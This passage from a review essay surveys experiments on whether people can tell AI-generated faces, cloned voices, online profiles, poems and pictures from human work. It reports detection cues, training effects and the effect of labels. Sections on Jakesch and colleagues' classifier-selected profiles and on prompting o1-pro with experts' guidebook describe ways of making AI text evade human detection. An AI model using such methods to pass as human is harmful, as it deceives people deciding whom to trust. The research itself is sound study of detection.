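The strongest evidence against hyperrealism for white faces comes from Sulimani and colleagues. They used 32 AI faces from a commercial website and 32 photographs from a research database, all of white people with neutral expressions, and cropped out the hair and the outline of the face. Their 54 judges were right about 65% of the time for both the AI faces and the photographs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Miller and colleagues, because the two studies used different generators and photographs. The judges had also rated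 the AI faces as much more attractive (4.6 out of 7, against 3.6 for the real ones), and people tend to use attractiveness correctly as a cue.

Before classifying the faces, the judges in this experiment took a memory test, and they recognised AI faces more often than real ones (73% against 67%), although face-space theory predicts that typical faces are harder to remember. On each trial, judges saw two faces side by side and picked the one they had seen before, and the result depended on which faces were paired. When both faces were AI-generated, judges were right 66% of the time, compared with 75% when both were real. The AI faces came out ahead only when the two kinds were mixed. In those trials, judges wrongly picked the AI face 42% of the time when they had seen the real one, but wrongly picked the real face only 20% of the time when they had seen the AI one. So they seem to have favoured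 the AI face, as if it looked familiar whether or not they had seen it. This fits face-space theory, which predicts that AI faces will be hard to tell apart and feel familiar.

### Cloned voices

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same effect in speech. The researchers used ElevenLabs software to clone 40 people's voices, each from about four minutes of recorded speech. They also generated 40 voices that weren't based on anyone in particular. Fifty listeners compared the clones with the human voices, and another fifty compared the generic voices with the human voices.

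The clones could sound as real as the human recordings, but listeners did not judge them more real. The researchers had predicted hyperrealism, particularly for the clones, and had prepared the recordings in a way that should have made it easier to find. They removed breaths and background noise from every recording, and used no human recordings with stutters or hesitations, so listeners lost some of the cues that might have given the real people away. (Both kinds of AI voice did sound more dominant than the human ones.)

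Ivory and colleagues played the human recordings and the clones to their own judges, who were slightly more likely to call the human voices real (about 56%, compared with 49% of the clones). *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, found instead that listeners were more likely to rate trained AI voices as human when the voices had no label. This may be because people expect a calm, even voice in a mindfulness exercise. In ordinary speech, the same evenness might make a voice seem less human.

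### Confidence

Mistakes about a face do less harm when the judges know they are unsure. Miller and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer, and expected those who made the most errors to be the least confident. This was roughly true for real faces, but for AI faces, judges who made more errors tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.39.

The researchers describe this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people who are worst at a task overestimate themselves most. But the correlations could have a simpler explanation. Someone who readily and confidently answers "human" will make many mistakes on AI faces and few on real ones, which would produce both patterns. Better evidence comes from meta-d′, which measures whether a judge's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their general level of confidence.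 Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of the judges and tended to be lowest for those with the lowest d′.

Anyone who takes good proportions as a sign of a real person will be most confident, and most often wrong, about the best-proportioned AI faces, even if they aren't unusually vain. Later results on faces are consistent with this. Dunn and colleagues' ordinary judges scored at chance, and their confidence had no relation to their accuracy. The super-recognisers did better than chance and were more likely to be right when they felt sure. Ivory and colleagues' judges also did better than chance on faces, and their average confidence was 3.8 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.5 for wrong ones. The results for voices fit less well, because the same judges scored a little above chance but their confidence was a slightly worse than chance guide to which answers were right.

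Experience with older or weaker AI can also make people overconfident. Early AI faces often had distorted teeth or glasses that merged into the skin, and many people still look for such flaws. Amy Dawel, a psychologist who worked on the studies by Miller and by Dunn, says in Gilbert (2026), *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, that people who have played with popular AI tools often think they can still spot AI faces, because those tools don't show how realistic the best face generators are.

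### Five minutes of training

If judges misread the cues, teaching them better ones might help. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a lesson of about five minutes. In it, people learned about flaws that AI sometimes leaves in a face, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline, and then practiced on ten faces with feedback. The test used 80 photographs and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Three-quarters of the faces were white.

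A lesson like this could make people more suspicious without making them better at telling AI faces from real ones. They would then catch more AI faces but also reject more real ones. To distinguish suspicion from improved detection, Gray and colleagues calculated d′ and response bias. They also ran a second experiment in which judges saw an AI face and a real one together and had to pick the AI. Being more suspicious doesn't help in that task because one of the two faces is always fake.

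| Group | AI faces caught, one at a time | d′ | c | Correct with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | −0.34 | 42% |
| Typical people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | −0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | +0.02 | 64% |

(Gray and colleagues report c with the opposite sign.)

In both experiments, typical participants without training judged the AI faces real more often than the photographs, which makes this study the best replication of hyperrealism with a newer generator. A second group of untrained volunteers, who had tested as ordinary at face recognition, scored nearly the same. This counts against the idea that keen volunteers are immune to the effect.

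Training made people more suspicious and also better at telling real faces from AI ones. Both groups lost their leaning towards "real" (c moved to about zero), and d′ rose by a similar amount in each, as did the scores with pairs. The super-recognisers' averages imply that they wrongly rejected about 37% of the real faces with or without training, so they caught more AI faces while rejecting almost no additional real ones. Typical people gained less in practice, because training stopped them from preferring the AI faces but only brought them up to the level of guessing.

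The trained and untrained groups were different people. The trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some tests of face recognition, so greater ability is unlikely to explain why they did better. But trained people also took longer. Typical people with training spent about 3.0 seconds on each face, compared with 1.6 for those without it, so some of the difference in accuracy may have come from looking more carefully.

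Rehman and colleagues tested the same people before and after training. Of their 184 participants, 95 had a training session halfway through and the rest had the option of a coffee break, which made almost no difference. Training raised the share of AI faces that people caught from 57% to 79%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. Overall accuracy rose by less than four percentage points, so training mostly made people more likely to call any face AI-generated.

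The StyleGAN2 faces were an exception. If training had only made the judges more suspicious, by the amount that their errors on real faces suggest, the share of StyleGAN2 faces they caught would have risen from 25% to about 41%, but it rose to 63%. For the diffusion faces, the same calculation predicts a rise from 89% to 95%, which matches the result. With only four faces of each kind before the training and four after, this is only a hint, but it agrees with Gray and colleagues that people can learn to recognize some of the signs of a GAN face. Both lessons depended on visible flaws, however, and Gray and colleagues expect training to help less as generators leave fewer of them.

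## Profiles selected because judges would think them human

People use online profiles to make decisions about strangers, such as whether to hire them, date them or stay in their homes, as the communication researcher Jeff Hancock notes in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023). In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman tested whether people can tell when an AI has written such a profile. They then used their judges' mistakes to select AI profiles that seemed more human than those written by people.

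The AI profiles in this study came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. The journal received the paper in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The researchers trained each model further on the kind of text it had to imitate. They trained GPT-2 on 28,890 host profiles from Airbnb, and GPT-3 on 59,940 texts from the dating site OkCupid and, separately, on 37,450 profiles from Guru.com, where companies find freelance workers.

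The six experiments had 4,600 participants in total. In the three main ones, each judge read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them real, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Jakesch and colleagues counted the two highest ratings as "human" and the other three, including "not sure", as suspicion. This lowers the share of both real and AI profiles counted as "human".

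Judges correctly classified 52.2% of the Airbnb profiles, 51.4% of the dating profiles and 50.3% of the job profiles. With so many judgements, the Airbnb figure may reflect a real edge over guessing, but one too small to help anyone choose a place to stay. Half of the judges of dating profiles could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, by getting at least nine of 12 right, and they scored 51.6%. Half of the judges of job profiles learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they scored 51.2%.

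### Rules that the judges shared

The judges agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce. Jakesch and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and found a value of 0.07, which was small but reliably above zero. Guessing would not explain this agreement, and neither would an ability to recognise AI text, because the judges were right only about half the time. They must have been reacting to the same features of the profiles, and on balance those features were almost no help in identifying the writer.

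To find the features, the researchers began with the reasons judges gave. About 40% of the explanations mentioned content, such as family and life experience, 28% mentioned grammar and 24% mentioned tone. The researchers then analyzed the profiles. Software counted things like pronouns and long words, and another 1,300 people marked which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

Two statistical models then related 15 of these features to the judges' verdicts and to the true source, which amounts to a lens model. The results are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the feature is associated with AI and a value below 1 means it is associated with people. The table gives the most important ratios.

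| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio for judges suspecting AI | Odds ratio for actually being AI | How judges used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Correctly |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Correctly |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Correctly |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Backwards |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Backwards |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Backwards |
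| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Backwards |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | As a sign of a person, with no clear validity |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | As a sign of a person, with no clear validity |
| Greater length | 0.90 | 1.08 | As a sign of a person, with no clear validity |

Judges were right to suspect profiles that made no sense or repeated themselves. They also took grammatical errors and long words as signs of AI, but both were more common in the real profiles. They took contractions such as "I'm" as signs of a human writer, although these were more common in the AI profiles. Rare word pairs were one of the two most informative features in the table. Judges took them as a sign of AI, but they suggested a human writer, because language models tend to choose likely words. GPTZero used a similar statistical pattern to identify the humans in the Turing test transcripts.

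First-person pronouns and family words were about equally common in real and AI profiles, so relying on them only added noise to judges' decisions. The researchers treat length the same way, but the evidence for that is less clear. The model predicting whether a profile was real or AI-generated used only 4,690 observations, compared with 38,866 for the model predicting judges' verdicts, so it could have missed a modest tendency for AI profiles to be longer.

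No single feature had much influence. An odds ratio of 1.11 raises an even chance of suspicion only to about 53%. The judges' accuracy stayed near 50% because they used some valid features correctly and others backwards, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The 1,300 people who marked the texts were not asked whether AI had written them, but their marks indicated the source more accurately than the judges' answers did. Jakesch and colleagues tested a rule that classified a profile as AI-generated if at least a third of its markers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for judges asked directly. It benefited from combining two or three people's opinions of each profile, but it also ignored all the features that judges misread.

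Current models produce much less nonsense and repetition, so a judge who still has the habits in the table is probably left with only the less useful ones.

### Choosing profiles with a model of the judge

Judges share habits, which makes their verdicts predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict whether a judge would call a profile human. One used the features in the table, and the other, a small version of GPT-2, used only the text. The classifiers predicted the verdicts on new profiles with 57.6% and 58.1% accuracy. Both learned from the judges' verdicts rather than the profiles' true source, just as a reward model learns from raters' approval.

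The researchers then had the same language models write a large number of new profiles, and kept the fifth that a classifier rated most likely to seem human. They did not retrain the language models or give them any new instructions. For each type of profile, 200 new judges saw a mixture of real profiles, ordinary AI profiles and selected AI profiles. Averaged over the three types, the new judges gave these verdicts:

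| Profiles | Share that judges called human |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 51.7% |
| AI, not selected | 51.6% |
| AI, selected by a classifier | 65.7% |

Judges called the unselected AI profiles human exactly as often as the real ones, so selection alone produced the preference for the imitation. The d′ for people and the selected AI is about −0.36, close to the −0.38 calculated the same way for Miller and colleagues' white faces. The effect was largest for job profiles. The researchers selected these by combining both classifiers, and judges called 71% of them human.

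The classifier predicted a judge's verdict correctly 58% of the time, and nothing could have done much better because the judges disagreed so often. On a rough calculation, their kappa of 0.07 means that the chance of being judged human varied across profiles with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Even someone who knew the exact chance for every profile would predict a single judge's verdict correctly only about 61% of the time.

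Selection can also skip the profiles in the middle, where most prediction errors occur. The top fifth of a bell curve lies on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect classifier would have raised the AI's score by about 18 points, compared with 14 for the real classifiers.

The comparison favours the AI because the researchers selected the best of many AI profiles but took the real ones at random. Jones and Bergen similarly compared a tested persona with ordinary people. If the researchers had also kept only the most human-seeming fifth of the real profiles, those would presumably have scored higher too. But a fraudster can generate a thousand profiles and keep the best, while most people write one.

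### How an imitation can overtake the original

An imitation can be more convincing than a real person because judges have only a text's features to go by. Suppose that a judge calls a profile human 70% of the time when it mentions the writer's family, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that 40% of real profiles mention family. The judge will then call real profiles human 52% of the time:

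0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%

An AI that copies people faithfully will mention family in 40% of its profiles and also score 52%. An AI that mentions family every time will score 70%. If a share q of the profiles written by a person or an AI mention family, the writer's score is 40% + 30% × q. An AI therefore scores higher than people if it mentions family more often than they do.

So the AI gets past 52% only by imitating real profiles less accurately. Real profiles vary because people do, and some people leave out their families because they have other things to write about, which is a reason an AI doesn't have.

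The same thing happens with many cues as with the one in this example. A classifier gives each profile a total score for all the features that sway the judge, and selection keeps the profiles with the highest scores, whether or not those features are really more common among people. Jakesch and colleagues point out that writing about family makes a text seem more human but requires no advance in machine intelligence.

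### A judge who keeps learning

The argument depends on the judge's habits staying the same. Suppose half of the profiles come from people and half from an AI that always mentions family. Then only 29% of the profiles that mention family are real, while all the profiles that don't are real. A judge who found this out could reverse the rule and treat a mention of family as a sign of AI. The judge would then identify every AI profile and the 60% of real profiles that don't mention family, for an accuracy of 80%.

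The AI could respond by mentioning family less often, but the judge could still use any remaining difference between its rate and people's. With this one cue, the judge's best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the two rates. The judge has to guess only when the AI mentions family 40% of the time, as people do. Against a judge who keeps learning, the imitation can therefore lead only until the judge catches up, and after that it can at best reach parity.

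In generative adversarial training, which produced the StyleGAN faces, the network that judges whether faces are real or generated keeps training along with the generator. In theory, the process ends when the generated faces have exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the classifier does no better than chance.

People still judged white StyleGAN2 faces to be real more often than photographs of real faces, but this is consistent with the theory. The generator was trained against a network rather than against people, who saw the faces only after training and never learned when their rules for judging them failed.

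It is less clear whether people can learn to judge better from feedback. Telling judges the answers made almost no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, but it improved accuracy in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 254 Czech speakers read pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, both continuing the same original text. Judges who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others, and they improved as they went on.

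The feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening judges' tendency to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Judges found the AI's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so always following that rule would have given the right answer only about 30% of the time. A few judges without feedback were consistently wrong, and that group as a whole scored below 50% when they felt most certain. Neither happened in the group with feedback, although its members still tended to pick the more readable passage as human.

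There are several possible reasons why feedback helped in one experiment and not the other. Milička and colleagues showed people the two texts side by side, so each answer came with a direct comparison, and gave them 17 pairs to learn from, while the judges of job profiles had 12 single texts. GPT-4o had also received only a prompt, while GPT-3 had trained on thousands of real profiles and may have given judges fewer clues. Practice may do little in general. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres. They were right about 59% of the time and improved too little with practice to matter, while two detection programs reached 88% accuracy.

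Jakesch and colleagues suggest changing the AI instead of the judge. Developers could give AI systems an "accent", a way of writing that people already associate with machines, and have them avoid the informal style that people wrongly take as human. Stanford HAI quotes Hancock comparing this to how a listener can effortlessly tell that a speaker is from the East Coast. Judges could then rely on their habits again. But this only works for developers who want their systems to be recognised, and a fraudster would use a different system.

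### Readers with experience of AI text

Some people are far better at recognizing AI writing than the judges described so far. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and AI models wrote the other half from the real articles' titles and subtitles. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones. Their accuracy was close to chance, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

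Five other readers, who frequently used language models for writing and editing, judged the same articles without training or feedback. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. Russell and colleagues found that the majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

These five readers were not typical users of ChatGPT. The researchers first tested a mixed group of five, and the one person who edited AI text every day did almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people with similar experience, gave them a short test of difficult articles, and tried those who passed on a full batch of 60. Only four of the ten scored the required 90%. The results for that first batch are inflated because readers had to do well on it to count as experts. But the other 240 articles were new to them, and the majority vote got 239 right.

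The inexperienced readers made some of the same mistakes as the profile judges. They suspected any unusual or "fancy" word and expected people to write more grammatically than AI. The experts knew that people make more grammatical errors, and they looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, lists of exactly three things, and quotations that all sounded like the same speaker. One expert noticed recurring names, and about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah.

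Knowing where the text came from is probably what helped these readers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for drafts and edits them knows that each one is AI text, whereas someone who scrolls past AI text online never learns what it was. This would explain why Milička and colleagues found no benefit from using AI often, since they asked about use of any kind. One of the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study used language models every day, but not for writing.

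Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies of people's ability to recognise AI content, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-written academic texts and 64% of the human ones. Experienced reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery also had difficulty judging research abstracts from their own field. Knowing what a good abstract contains may not help these reviewers if a language model can write one too.

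A reader can also learn the habits of AI text from someone else. For *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write introductions to 60 published linguistics papers. They gave a student a summary of how models and people tend to organise introductions. Models include nearly every expected step, such as pointing out a gap in earlier research, while human authors often leave steps out. The student then judged the 60 AI introductions and the 60 originals one at a time and got 108 of the 120 right. This was only one reader, but the result suggests that recent models still have habits people can learn to spot.

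Software also finds such habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer also worked on, tested language models as judges instead of people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, accuracy ranged from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The cues the models cited included hedged claims and explicitly stated morals, which a human reader could also look for.

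Closer imitation makes detection harder. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on text from three leading models. When the models were given a plain request, the detectors missed at most 1% of the AI passages. When the models saw five passages by an author and had to write in that author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

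Nobody in these studies tried Jakesch and colleagues' method on experienced readers, by training a classifier on their verdicts and keeping the AI articles it predicted they would accept as human. Russell and colleagues came closest. They paid their experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro model to write articles that a reader using it would not detect. One expert then detected none of the AI articles. That expert had already missed most of o1-pro's ordinary articles, because he or she took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, as the judges of profiles did.

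The other four experts still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles, and the majority vote was right every time. One expert looked at vocabulary, another at flow and another at whether the quotations sounded natural, so an article that satisfied one could still look wrong to the rest. A majority vote gives much less protection when judges share mistaken rules, because a profile chosen to fool one judge is likely to fool the others.

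## AI poems and pictures taken for human work

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh ran the best-known experiment on AI poetry, published in 2024 as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They asked readers to judge who had written a poem and, separately, how good it was. They used five fairly short, lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then told ChatGPT-3.5 to write short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had selected the most convincing imitations in their study of profiles.

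According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet. They made 16,340 judgements in all. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports in its review of research on AI poetry that 46.6% were correct. Since each reader saw equal numbers of real and AI poems, readers must have called the AI poems human about seven percentage points more often than the real ones. Guessing would almost never produce that gap over so many judgements, though they covered only 100 different poems.

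In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. One group of 230 was told nothing about the authors and, after rating each poem, judged whether a person had written it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a reanalysis, reports that this group rated the quality of the AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 on average, and the human poems at 4.18. The group judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems to be written by a person. That gives a d′ of about −0.15, a much weaker preference than the −0.49 for white faces.

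### Difficulty mistaken for nonsense

Porter and Machery think readers misread two cues. When explaining their verdicts, readers used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI ones. Readers seem to have mistaken the complexity of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The AI poems were easier to follow. An imitation of Lord Byron, for example, opens "She walks the earth with grace and pride, / A beauty that cannot be denied". Readers liked such poems more, and Porter and Machery think they took this as a sign that a person had written them.

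Most participants had little experience with poetry to correct these impressions. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with their assigned poet. The more experienced readers did not do measurably better, but there were few of them.

People preferred easy verse to difficult verse long before computers wrote poetry. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards described giving students 13 poems without the poets' names. They praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and one student could find "no other reaction except disgust" for a sonnet by John Donne.

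### Which objections weaken which finding

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, mentions Richards's experiment in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the most detailed criticism of the study. He objects first to the word "indistinguishable". He found that a simple rule correctly identifies about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, but when he tried it on an anthology of 702 human poems, it classified about 85% of them correctly.

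This complaint about the title is fair, and the readers' score, reliably below 50%, supports it. But it doesn't weaken the finding about origin. The judges failed to use the rhymes, which were good evidence of who wrote the poems, just as the Turing test judges failed to use the statistical patterns that GPTZero found in the transcripts.

The poet Jen Benka, a former head of the Academy of American Poets, argues in an essay for Literary Hub that rhyme may have tipped both experiments towards ChatGPT because it is the one formal feature anyone can recognise. If readers expect real poets to rhyme, that would help explain why they misjudged the poems' origin, but it wouldn't change the finding that they did. The objection casts more doubt on the ratings, because readers who gave a poem high marks for its sound may only have noticed that it rhymed.

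The choice of poems limits both findings. Benka notes that seven of the ten poets were born in the 19th century or earlier, and four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which an unprepared reader could easily take for a malfunction. Davis suspects that poets who wrote for a wider audience, such as Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost, would have got better ratings. Readers would presumably also have mistaken less of their work for incoherence. Benka also doubts the website that supplied the poems, but doesn't identify an error in any of them.

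Davis also found that two of the 50 AI poems copied lines from real ones. One imitation of Chaucer was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one imitation of Emily Dickinson began with a whole stanza by Dickinson. Readers who called these two poems human were partly right. But even if every reader did so, the two poems would have raised the average share of readers who called the AI poems human by less than two percentage points.

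The remaining criticism is only about quality. Davis found almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the 50 AI poems, and he quotes lines such as "In smoky cafes, we sip and chat, / Lost in thought and deep combat", from an imitation of Allen Ginsberg. He thinks it is close to an objective truth that Walt Whitman's real poem is better than the imitation, but he accepts that someone might reasonably prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation. The ratings can't prove him wrong about quality, but his argument gives no reason to doubt that readers liked the AI poems more.

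Other poetry tests suggest that readers do not mistake AI poems for human work very consistently. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates called 54% of poems by established poets human and 52% of the AI's, which is close to chance. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry called 42.5% of the human poems human and about 54% of the AI ones. But they made only 320 judgements, and the paper gives two conflicting figures for how often they misjudged the human poems.

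### Favourites judged to be human

Chen and colleagues looked for the link between liking and believed authorship in a much larger set of judgements about pictures. In autumn 2024, the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and 11,123 people judged which were which. The human works ranged from 15th-century panel paintings to digital art, and the writer had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands. People judged 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI pictures to be human, which gives a d′ of about 0.53. They did not prefer the imitations when judging origin, but six of the ten pictures most often named as favourites were by AI.

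People chose their favourite picture at the end, and 9,152 of them had also judged the picture they chose. They called it human 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for everyone else judging the same pictures. After Chen and colleagues allowed for how readily each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to people in general, people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite.

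The effect was almost the same size for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), and it was positive for all 50 pictures. Recognising famous paintings can't explain it, because people who had seen none of the pictures before showed the same effect. Liking a picture mainly lowered people's threshold for answering "human" (c fell by 0.66) and did little to help them tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones. It therefore made them more accurate about human-made favourites and less accurate about AI-made ones.

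Even among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a person had made it. Yet this group was the most accurate overall, at 63.9%. The AI pictures they chose tended to be ones that looked human-made to everybody.

The poetry data showed the same link, with readers rating each poem's quality *before* judging who wrote it. Each extra rating point went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance that a reader judged the poem human, again for both AI and human poems. The AI poems were rated 1.12 points higher on average, so at that rate their higher ratings alone would have made them about 13 percentage points more likely to be judged human. The actual gap was six percentage points, so something else about the AI poems probably made them seem less human. This calculation is rough because the 11.5 figure comes from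 comparing different readers of the same poem.

Chen and colleagues give four possible explanations for the link:

- People enjoy a work more because they already believe that a person made it.
- People treat their enjoyment as evidence. If a picture moves them, they conclude that somebody with feelings must be behind it.
- Something else that a person sees in the work, such as a sense of intention, raises both the liking and the belief.
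- Having given one answer, people give another that is consistent with it.

There is some evidence that believing a work is human makes people enjoy it more, and some that enjoying it makes them believe it is human. The link was strongest among people who disliked AI art, which fits the first explanation, but it was still 16.6 points among those who rated AI art most highly, who have less reason to mark down a picture for being AI. Some people clearly do treat merit as evidence of human work. In Porter and Machery's first experiment, only 8.5% of readers' explanations for their verdicts mentioned beauty, emotion or meaning, but 90% of the verdicts explained that way were "human".

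Neither experiment manipulated how much people liked a work, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking for ratings first helps little, because a reader may have decided who wrote a poem after two lines, before rating it. Chen and colleagues suggest making people aware of an irrelevant source of their pleasure, such as a good mood. This should weaken the link between pleasure and "human" verdicts if people use pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but change little if the belief comes first. Until somebody runs that experiment, Porter and Machery's account of liking as a cue is plausible but unproven.

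Another experiment shows that people can prefer AI pictures without mistaking them for human work. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures in similar styles from OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. One group of 127 students chose the picture they liked more in each pair, and on average favoured the AI's. Another 137 tried to identify the AI picture in each pair and did better than chance. The AI pictures the first group liked most also tended to be the easiest for the second group to detect.

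This result can be reconciled with that of Chen and colleagues, who compared people's verdicts on the same picture, whereas van Hees and colleagues compared different pictures. Whatever made some AI pictures attractive may also have helped people spot them, since the participants knew that every pair included one AI picture.

### What a label does

Researchers can change who people believe made a work more easily than how much they like it, because they can tell people who made it. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, the other 466 people read the same ten poems with either a poet's name or a note that an AI program had written them. Those who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher. Similarly, readers who saw no labels rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI. But the human label also named a known poet, whose reputation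 may explain some of the label's effect.

The largest study of such labels is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Readers rated the same writing lower when told that an AI had written it or helped write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average drop of 6.2%. Presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator didn't reliably reduce the drop. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

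Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for an AI label when 254 people read a story of about 200 words by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers rated the story about 4% lower with an AI label than with a human one, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size. The AI label also lowered readers' estimate of how long the story had taken to write from 148 minutes to six.

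A lower rating may not change what people do. Abel, of Bowdoin College, found that 654 readers gave a lower rating to a short story labelled as AI-written, but spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

Labels also influence AI judges. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, under correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. The labels biased people towards writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and biased 13 AI models by 34.3 points.

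The same reader may prefer an AI poem when its author is hidden and rate it lower when they know AI wrote it. These results are compatible because a blind comparison measures the reader's response to the words, while a label changes only what the reader believes about them. Porter and Machery interpret the effect of labels as a sign that readers underestimate what AI can do. Benka suggests that readers may want another person behind the poem. If so, lowering their rating isn't a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake to value a letter less after learning that a secretary wrote it.

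### The kitsch argument

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) try to explain how AI writing can please readers and still seem hollow. They define kitsch, mainly following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, as a competent, conventional depiction of something that reliably stirs a common emotion. Anyone can recognise the subject at once, and the depiction adds nothing to what people already associate with it. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris but means nothing to someone who has never been there.

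Klinge and colleagues argue that the way language models are trained leads almost inevitably to kitsch. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which favours common phrasing and themes. RLHF then adjusts it towards what people like. They add that a model has no inner life and so nothing of its own to communicate, a philosophical claim that no reading experiment can test. The rest of their argument fits a well-supported idea in psychology, that people like things more when they can take them in easily. This would explain why readers enjoyed ChatGPT's undemanding poems, a response similar to finding typical faces familiar.

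One study tested whether readers notice kitsch in AI fiction, using ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each story and then wrote its own version from the summary. 101 people, who did not know which stories were AI-written, chose the kitschier story in a pair and the one they enjoyed more. They picked the AI story as kitschier in 59.5% of cases and as more enjoyable in 67%.

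The first of these figures depends heavily on which of four definitions of kitsch a participant chose. Those who defined it as emotionally charged writing found the AI story kitschier 85% of the time, but those who defined it as bad art did so only 32% of the time. Readers in all four groups tended to enjoy the AI stories more. Even if the experiment shows only that GPT-4o's stories are sentimental and easy to read, that gives Klinge and colleagues most of what they need to show that enjoyment is a poor measure of artistic value.

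### Expert and lay readers

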